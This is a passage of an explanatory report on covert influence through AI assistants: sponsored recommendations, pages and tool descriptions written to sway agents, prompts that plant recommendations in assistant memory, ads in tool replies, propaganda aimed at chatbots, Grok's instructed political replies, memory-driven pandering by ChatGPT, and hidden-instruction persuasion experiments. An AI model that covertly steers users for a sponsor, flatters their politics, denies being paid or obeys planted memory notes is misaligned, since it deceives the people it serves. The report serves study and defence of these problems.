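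The effect of the labels is also uncertain. They reduced sponsored choices by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The labels may have had no effect, or they may have prevented as many as a quarter of the sponsored choices made under open persuasion. The researchers also ran the labelled condition two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits. A British experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), found that people were less persuaded when a notice disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them.

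### Praise for the sponsor, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues also coded the conversations in the three persuasion conditions for eleven sales tactics. Extravagant praise was nearly universal, and chatbots in the open persuasion condition used it 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice, but caveats about the rival books did. Compared with equal treatment, attaching caveats to all the rivals and none of the sponsored books was associated with a 21-point higher chance of a sponsored choice. The figure was 19 points for dull descriptions of the rivals and 12 points for tailoring the pitch to the reader.

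The experiment cannot establish that criticizing competing products works better than praising the sponsored one, because the chatbot chose its own tactics as each conversation developed. Suppose a reader wants a short, cheerful mystery, and the sponsored book happens to be one, while the four competing books are long and bleak. The chatbot warns her about the other four, and she picks the sponsored book. Her choice would be associated with the warnings, even though she would probably have made it without them.

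The result for praise has a different problem. If nearly every conversation lavishly praises the sponsored book, there are hardly any without praise to compare, so praise could have a large effect and still show no association. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots instructed only to praise or only to add caveats.

Even as a correlation, the finding is useful to anyone looking for affiliate steering. An assistant could steer users towards Pelham's flight by mentioning that Norvik's connection is a little tight, without praising Pelham at all. A search for promotional language would miss that remark, which might even be true.

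### Were the readers harmed?

People whom the chatbot persuaded kept their books about as often as people who had used the search engine, and were about as confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion created real conviction. A defender of affiliate steering could go further and say that nobody lost anything, since the readers got books they wanted and most kept them after learning the truth.

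That argument relies on fewer people than it appears to. In the open persuasion condition, 152 of the 404 participants initially kept their book, and the other 252 preferred a dollar. After the explanation, 26 of the 152, or about one in six, switched to the dollar, and five people switched the other way. The figures also combine people who had chosen sponsored books with people who had not, so the proportion of steered readers who changed their minds is unknown and could be higher.

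Whether a reader keeps the book is also an unreliable measure of its value. If a chatbot calls a novel a masterpiece, she may overestimate its worth when she compares it with the dollar, even after learning about the sponsorship. Asking people a month later whether they had read the book and liked it would be more informative.

The design also left little room for harm. The sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, so on average they were as good as the others and cost no more, and someone steered to one might be no worse off. Commissions are different because sellers choose to pay them, and a seller with an expensive or mediocre product may have the most to gain. The traveller who books Pelham is $300 worse off, even if she is pleased with the flight.

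It is hard to say how far the 61.2 per cent would carry over to other purchases, because the stakes were low. Most participants valued a book that cost about $7 at less than a dollar, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, though many people would do so before spending $900. The low stakes and this restriction probably make the effect larger than it would be for a flight or a mortgage. Random sponsorship probably makes it smaller, because a real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book. The experiment covered a single session of about ten minutes, and repeated use could make people either more trusting or more suspicious.

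The two sets of results can't be combined to show how many people would pay $900 for a $600 flight because an assistant suggested it. Wu and colleagues measured how often models recommend an overpriced flight, but no human read the recommendations. People did read the sales pitches in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which measured how often they followed them, but the sponsored books were not overpriced. Liu's simulation, in which one model writes sales messages for a travel agency and others play the customers, comes closer. Messages from a commission-aware agent raised acceptance of a travel package by 7.7 percentage points with one simulated customer and 3.5 with another. But Liu chose cases in which the customer was close to undecided and compared the messages with a bare list of facts, so some of the increase may come from ordinary sales language rather than the commission.

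## Influence that enters from web pages, memory and tools

In the tests of commission-driven advice, the system prompt told the model which sellers to favour. A seller can also influence the model without the operator's help. Suppose a café owner asks an assistant which accounting software to buy, and Brindle, an invented software company, wants the assistant to recommend its product. Brindle could write web pages that the assistant is likely to find and favour, get the assistant to store a note saying that Brindle is the best, or pay the owner of an external tool that the assistant consults. In each case the provider may believe that its assistant is giving independent advice.

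### Pages written for models

Companies have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search engines. Generative engine optimisation applies the same idea to AI answers, so that a model will retrieve a page, cite it or repeat its claims. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024, cited by Qiu and Mei) found that this can make chosen sources more visible in models' answers. According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr found that specially written web pages and plugin documentation made AI search engines promote an attacker's products.

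Those are early results, and later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on what the seller changes. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the features of hotels and measured how each one affected the chance that a model would recommend them. A top guest rating raised that chance by 31.6 percentage points, an environmental certificate raised it by 11.6, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Replying to guests' reviews, which the optimisation industry recommends, made no detectable difference. A dishonest hotel could use these figures to decide which features to fake.

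Rewording a product description can also influence what AI shopping agents buy, though not reliably. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had agents choose between eight products 200 times. A second model, which was given data on how often the agents chose each rival and told not to invent features, then rewrote one product's description. When the agents shopped again, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the cases showed no statistically significant change, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. The researchers changed one description at a time, so they could not say what would happen if every seller did the same.

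Nothing in that experiment was obviously dishonest, and a clearer description may help the buyer as well as the seller. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) instead added false cues of quality to inferior options, and found that these could lead even highly capable models to miss the best option.

A useful test is whether the seller would be happy for the customer to read the text. Brindle would gladly show the café owner its price table, but it would not want her to find a hidden instruction for her assistant to ignore other companies. Ordinary sales talk falls somewhere in between. The café owner would probably discount a claim that Brindle is "world-class" if she read it herself, but if her assistant reads the page for her, she never sees the claim, and the assistant may take it more seriously than she would.

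### Recommendations planted in memory

A note in an assistant's memory can affect many later conversations, whereas a web page can affect an answer only if the assistant retrieves it. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant such notes with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

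Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to insert whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Ready-made website plugins let companies use such prompts with little skill.

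If the café owner clicks Brindle's button, she could in principle read the whole request. The influence becomes covert weeks later, when she asks about accounting software and the assistant treats the note as her own preference, so a planted recommendation looks like good personalisation. She can find the note in her memory settings and delete it, but only if something makes her suspicious enough to look.

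Microsoft counted attempts, and does not say how many assistants stored the notes or how often a stored note changed a recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviours. The company sells an assistant and security software, which gives it an interest in publicising the threat and its own defences. But its count of 31 companies is probably too low, because it looked mainly at email and these buttons are normally on web pages.

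### Tools that return ads

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain that an agent can run on the same model as a chatbot but can also call external tools and query databases with little human involvement. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for requests and replies. An MCP server might look up flights and return a list that goes straight into the model's input, and whoever runs the server can put an ad in that list.

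Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often tools carry advertising. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 public server addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. They sent harmless queries to tools that only read information, then searched the replies and the servers' own descriptions for signs of advertising. They found evidence of ads on 579 of the responding servers (0.57 per cent), and 226 of those returned ads in reply to the queries. Among 122,656 software packages that people can run on their own computers, only 52 served ads.

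Of the 6,499 ads the researchers examined, only 9.3 per cent had an explicit "sponsored" label and 30 per cent named the advertiser. About 42 per cent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the server owner's site, so an agent would have to open the link to learn what it was recommending.

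The servers also adapted the ads to the request. Asking the same question twice produced almost identical ads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers changed the topic, or kept the topic but asked where to buy something. Disclosure did not vary with the request, so a tool that left its ads unlabeled for someone who was just curious also left them unlabeled for someone about to spend money.

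Most of the ads that the researchers traced to a server's owner were affiliate links, which the owner may have attached to products that would have appeared anyway. Paid items that can change which products appear, or their order, were much rarer. The researchers found 197 of them on nine servers.

The figure of 0.57 per cent is a share of servers and doesn't reflect how much each one is used, so one popular shopping tool could show more ads than hundreds of neglected ones. The researchers could not inspect the roughly 160,000 servers that required a login, and they did not test whether an assistant would pass the ads on to its user. Advertising through tools therefore exists but is uncommon on public servers, and nobody knows how much of it reaches people. The researchers also identified 173 advertising networks aimed at agents, so people are preparing to expand this advertising.

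### How tool choice removes rivals

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, and it chooses between them by reading descriptions that the tools' owners wrote. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether praise in those descriptions affects the choice by giving two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of equally suitable tools. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise to one description, such as calling the tool popular, made the models pick that tool about 43 percentage points more often. When the two descriptions were identical, the first tool on the list had an advantage of about 72 points.

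Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that would fail. In one task the agent had to process a 300-megabyte file, and the praised tool could process only 5 megabytes. GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool in half the trials without praise and in 80 per cent with it. But praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. The models made these mistakes when they had to compare numbers, and GPT-5.4-mini made fewer of them, so larger models may make fewer still.

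An agent's choice of tool affects the user more than its choice of a product from a list. If the café owner's agent picks a comparison tool that omits Brindle's main competitor, no later step can restore the competitor to the list, even if the answer looks balanced.

AI assistants can also leave out rival sellers when no one has paid for it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 agent models on shopping, accommodation and academic search. Most preferred listings from Booking.com and many avoided Expedia, even when the listings met the user's requirements equally well. When the researchers changed only an item's stated source, every model chose the item more often under the name of a preferred source. Sellers can also be missing because they shut agents out. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside shopping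 agents. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a sponsor removed a missing seller.

### When the agent does the buying

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents an economic model that distinguishes an assistant that gives the consumer a shortlist from an agent that selects one product for her. She can still notice a "Sponsored" label and compare the alternatives on a shortlist, but she can only accept or reject an agent's choice. The model assumes that the agent always finds the product that suits her best, though experiments suggest that real agents sometimes fail to do so.

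Allouah and colleagues ran the most detailed of these. They showed agents a page of eight products in two rows of four, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. They used 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

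| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents counted the "Sponsored" tag slightly against a product and the shop's endorsement strongly in its favor. The researchers had assigned both tags at random, so neither indicated quality. The endorsement swayed Claude Sonnet 4 as much as a price cut of almost half. A shop that gave such a badge to its own products, or sold the badge, could influence agents far more than an ordinary advertiser could.

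The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag does not mean that advertising to agents fails, because advertisers also buy a better position. The researchers used a conditional logit model, in which each product has a score U and the chance that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. Adding an amount b to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(b). For Claude Sonnet 4, the tag has a b of −0.135, which multiplies the odds by 0.87. Moving from the bottom row to the top has a b of 1.224, which multiplies them by 3.4. An advertiser who gets both would see its chance rise from 10 per cent to about 25. The same calculation gives about 20 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cared less about rows.

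Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce their position bias much, and the bias persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) likewise found that an agent chose the first of two options in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, although the researchers had balanced the order of the options.

These models are old, and position may matter less to agents that reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents inspect more listings than people do and rely less on rank when choosing which to inspect. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at low levels of reasoning. A company that limits its shopping agent's reasoning to save money may therefore also make the agent easier for advertisers to influence.

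The agents' bias against sponsored products seems to contradict the flight tests by Wu and colleagues. The results probably differ because of whom the agent works for. Allouah and colleagues told their agents that they were personal shopping assistants, whereas the models in the flight tests worked for a booking website. In separate research from September 2026, Wadi and Ma varied the agent's employer directly and, according to Pouryousef and colleagues, found that the penalty for a "Sponsored" label weakens when the system prompt says that the agent works for a booking platform.

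An agent's scepticism also depends on ads being labelled. In Wang's exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of them chose a heavily promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points. A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners affected only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If fewer than a tenth of the ads on real tool servers are explicitly labelled, agents will usually lack the cue that made them sceptical in this test.

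### Propaganda sites aimed at chatbots

Political groups can use the same routes. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year, mostly copied from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are meant for the software that gathers text for AI models. The researchers infer this from how the sites operate, and the owners have not admitted it.

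Researchers disagree about how well the network influences chatbots. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots with false claims the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues published a study of four chatbots in which about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and about 8 per cent referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. They thought the main cause was a shortage of reliable articles on obscure subjects, which left the chatbots with little but propaganda to retrieve.

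The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Some of NewsGuard's prompts took the false claim for granted and others asked for help spreading it, so its figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Neither figure measures how much the network changed chatbots' answers, because the network mostly repeats claims that appear elsewhere, and a chatbot might have found them there without it. To measure the network's influence, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without its pages in the search results. This test would still miss anything a model had absorbed from the network in training.

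If Alyukov and colleagues are right, blocking the network would achieve less than publishing reliable articles on the subjects it exploits. Either way, the sponsor is someone other than the provider, unlike when a provider slants its own model. A reader may see one of the network's sites cited without knowing who runs it.

### Who is responsible when the provider was not paid

OpenAI could keep its promise of "answer independence" and a user could still receive an answer that an advertiser had shaped by paying someone else. OpenAI would not have known about the payment or earned anything from it, so it would be odd to blame the company as if it had sold the recommendation.

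When Brindle plants a note in the café owner's assistant, most of the blame belongs to Brindle, which wrote the note and profits from it. The provider cannot disclose influence it does not know about, which supports Qiu and Mei's view that better security is the remedy for steering by outsiders.

Tools that serve ads are harder to classify. The server's owner knows about the payment and can label the ad, but the label is only text in the model's input. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that the model may drop or reword it when writing the answer. The user would then see a covert ad even though the advertiser and the server's owner were both honest. Only the provider or the operator can make sure the label reaches the user, so they have some responsibility for these ads even if they earn nothing from them.

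A provider's defence that it cannot check the whole web is good for the first manipulated page, but weakens as the provider learns more. A newspaper that prints a letter from a secretly paid lobbyist has been deceived. If it discovers that lobbyists write many of its letters and changes nothing, readers can reasonably blame it as well as the lobbyists.

A provider's control also differs between the three routes. It has little control over what a hotel writes on its own website, but much more over memory, because it decides whether a link can store a lasting preference without the user's explicit approval. Responsibility for tools falls partly on whoever connected them. An operator that adds a shopping tool to its service can read the tool's terms and test what it returns. A user who adds one herself has accepted some risk, but she normally sees only the finished answer and can't tell what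 the tool sent to the model.

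## Political nudging

Political nudging means shifting people's political views or votes through what an assistant emphasises, how it frames an issue or which arguments it offers in ordinary conversation. An assistant can do this without saying anything false. If someone asks why rents are rising, it might talk mostly about planning rules that restrict building, or mostly about landlords' profits. Both answers could be accurate, but they make different policies look sensible.

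In an experiment, a chatbot's framing alone can change people's opinions. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss the US defence budget with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one neutrally. On average, people's preferences moved toward the framing. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, so a sponsor that misjudges its audience could end up with less support.

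An answer's slant may come from the provider's instructions, a government's restrictions, the model's training or the information the system has about the user, and any of these could produce the same paragraph.

### Instructions from the provider

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes this happening in exchanges about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Because the replies made nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had written the response into the system.

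Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that an employee had broken company policy by making an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the employee had got around its review process. Musk had often made claims about South Africa similar to Grok's. The company had also blamed an employee in February, when someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

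*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok also explained its behaviour, attributing it to xAI's instructions. This was partly right, but a model can generate such an explanation whether or not it is true. The advertising chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment denied that it was being paid.

People noticed the South Africa replies almost immediately. Later changes to Grok were less obvious, and they came from the company. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using xAI's successive system prompts. In one version, xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and in another, not to trust the mainstream media blindly. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially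 on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025), so the instructions gave xAI only rough control.

At least one change to Grok's answers followed a complaint from Musk. WUSF (2025) reports that Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations.

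A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave the Times an approximate baseline. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, which suggests that the instructions caused most of the slant.

It is less clear that the influence was covert. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it was publishing them regularly in November. Anyone who knew where to look could read the instructions, although someone who only saw a reply on X would not know how the instructions had changed it. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading systems, so a similar change to one of their assistants would have been harder to discover.

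### Limits set by governments

Chinese law prohibits content that "incites subversion of state power" or endangers national security. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese government interprets these categories to include discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty. AI services must also register with the country's internet regulator before they launch.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for the Western models, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology cannot fully explain it.

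An outright refusal is hardly covert, since the user can see it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 politically sensitive topics, and some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Evasive answers are harder to recognise, because a user who has never heard of an event will not notice that the answer leaves it out.

These limits can spread beyond China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which R1's restrictions persisted across languages and carried over to models trained on its output. An operator in another country could build a service on one of those models and pass on a government's limits without knowing it.

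### Slant from training

Governments can also influence AI models made by companies they do not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both made by American companies, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, probably because models learn Chinese partly from state-controlled media. The people who wrote that text may never have thought about AI, unlike the owners of propaganda sites aimed at chatbots.

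Other slants have no obvious political source. In a 2026 test by The Washington Post, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80 per cent of the time, according to Digital Trends, while Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. OpenAI may not have intended the slant, since a model can pick one up from its training text or from the preferences of the people who rate its answers during training. The Post tested only short answers and did not measure whether they affected anyone's vote.

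An unintended slant is not covert influence, but it becomes harder to excuse if the provider learns of the slant and keeps it because the provider likes the results.

### Answers that lean towards the user

An assistant's political slant can also vary from user to user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT infers its users' demographics and remembers their opinions and preferences between conversations.

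Researchers at Princeton tested whether this affects what ChatGPT says about elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes their audit in the last days before the November midterms, which covered 160 American users in states with competitive Senate races. *AI Pandering* (2026) had studied ChatGPT and Grok using simulated users with invented political views, but the Princeton team used real people's accounts and histories.

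Each participant installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). They were not told which answers were generated with memory on. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

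With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed. ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. In one case, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

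The researchers published these preliminary results six days after the election and said the numbers could change as they refined their methods and data. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's name and approximate location.

The audit found a slant but no known sponsor. Answers moved in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, which looks more like flattery than a sponsor's influence. OpenAI might benefit if people keep using an assistant that agrees with them, but the audit does not show that OpenAI designed memory for this purpose. Users can also check for this kind of slant by turning memory off and asking again, whereas they cannot turn off a hidden instruction.

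### What persuasion experiments found

A slanted answer may not change anyone's mind. Much of the concern about political influence comes from experiments in which a short conversation with a chatbot changed people's views considerably.

The largest of these, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

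Hackenburg and colleagues also found that giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point to its persuasiveness, which is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to them. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

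The researchers then trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a large AI company.

The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be persuasive. But when the newer GPT-4o had this instruction, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive.

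The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods could shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI is more persuasive than skilled people.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to covert influence. They secretly gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither, then had 299 Republicans and Democrats use it for two tasks. In one, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

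The slanted chatbots influenced both Democrats and Republicans. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security. Only 54 per cent of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Those who did seemed to be influenced as much as the rest, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

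On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, although the researchers had not instructed it to.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the topics and required people to discuss them. Their results show how persuasive a chatbot can be once a political conversation begins, but not how often such conversations happen. Hackenburg and colleagues described a "critical bottleneck" in how willing people are to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey.

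### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday use. The researchers built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had features such as web search and voice conversations. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

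The 1,422 people in the covert group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The other two groups used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The hidden instruction told the model to wait until the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then work in "one or two sentences" for or against basic income, no more than once per conversation. Without a natural opening, the model was not to mention it. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions. AI companies also have an interest in it as a response to job losses.

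| Effect | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in attitude (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Greater sense that the assistant was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Greater sense that the assistant was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

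One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument. The effect of the hidden argument was barely statistically significant on the test the researchers had chosen in advance, and it did not show up in any of the seven weekly surveys taken during the eight weeks.

### Why so little got through

Exposure was limited because most conversations gave the assistant no opening to bring up basic income. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested financial questions on its home page, making the same changes for all three groups to keep them comparable. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had encountered basic income.

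Many other political issues would have given an assistant even fewer chances to nudge users. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. An assistant could create more chances by changing the subject, but Grok's replies about South Africa show how easily people notice that.

Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard the argument because of the instruction. If everyone had heard it, the overall effect would have roughly doubled, to about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

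The covert message was also weak. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a passing remark cannot have much effect. Repetition did not seem to make up for this. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those expected to give the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

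Hidden instructions worked better when people were already discussing the topic. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved people's views by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. Covert persuasion can therefore work for a time if the user is willing to discuss the subject at length.

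Even with the restrained instruction about basic income, people in the covert group were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or continue using it, although they trusted and used it about as much as everyone else.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered a single issue. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people's views are harder to change. But a provider could slant answers on many subjects at once, and several small shifts towards the same party might add up. Slanting answers on more subjects would also give outsiders more chances to discover the slant.

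A less cautious sponsor might have more influence. The researchers used only a system prompt, but a provider could train its model to be persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. It could also tell the model to make longer arguments, though users would be more likely to notice.

Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. This may have made them more sceptical than ordinary users. But the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more opportunities to influence them than normal use would.

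Four weeks is also a short time to build trust. People who trusted the assistant before the hidden arguments began moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence about companions, whose users may have confided in them for years. The researchers also cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so it is unknown whether the small effect lasted.

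A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose two million people vote in a referendum, and half of them use an assistant that secretly favours a yes vote. If this moves 1 per cent of those users from no to yes, 10,000 people change their votes and the margin changes by 20,000. With hundreds of millions of users, a provider could affect many such contests. Velez and colleagues compare the effect they found to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate. But a campaign has to pay for each advertisement, and its opponents can see it and respond. A provider could reach all its users by changing one instruction, possibly without anyone noticing.

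The 1 per cent figure is very uncertain, however. The experiment's estimate for the hypothetical vote ranged from a 1.6-point shift away from the assistant's position to a 3.7-point shift towards it. The design also makes the effect look larger than it would be in a real campaign. The assistant argued against each person's existing view, so nearly everyone could move in the intended direction. A sponsor that wanted a yes vote would waste many of its arguments on people who already planned to vote yes. It would also have to keep the instruction secret from millions of users who could compare the answers they received.

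AI assistants may have more opportunities for political influence as more people ask them about elections. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 8 to 40 per cent of American adults said they had done so, depending on the question. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms. A user who asks how to vote gives the assistant the opportunity that it usually lacked in the basic income experiment. But such requests are still rare. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, people asked for a voting recommendation in about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

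## What advertising and endorsement law requires

Advertising and endorsement law applies to covert influence mainly when someone has paid for it. Regulators in the United States and Europe have treated disguised advertising as deceptive for decades, and their rules cover a chatbot's paid product recommendations fairly well. The rules mostly don't cover a provider that slants its assistant's political answers for its own reasons.

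### Disguised advertising in the United States

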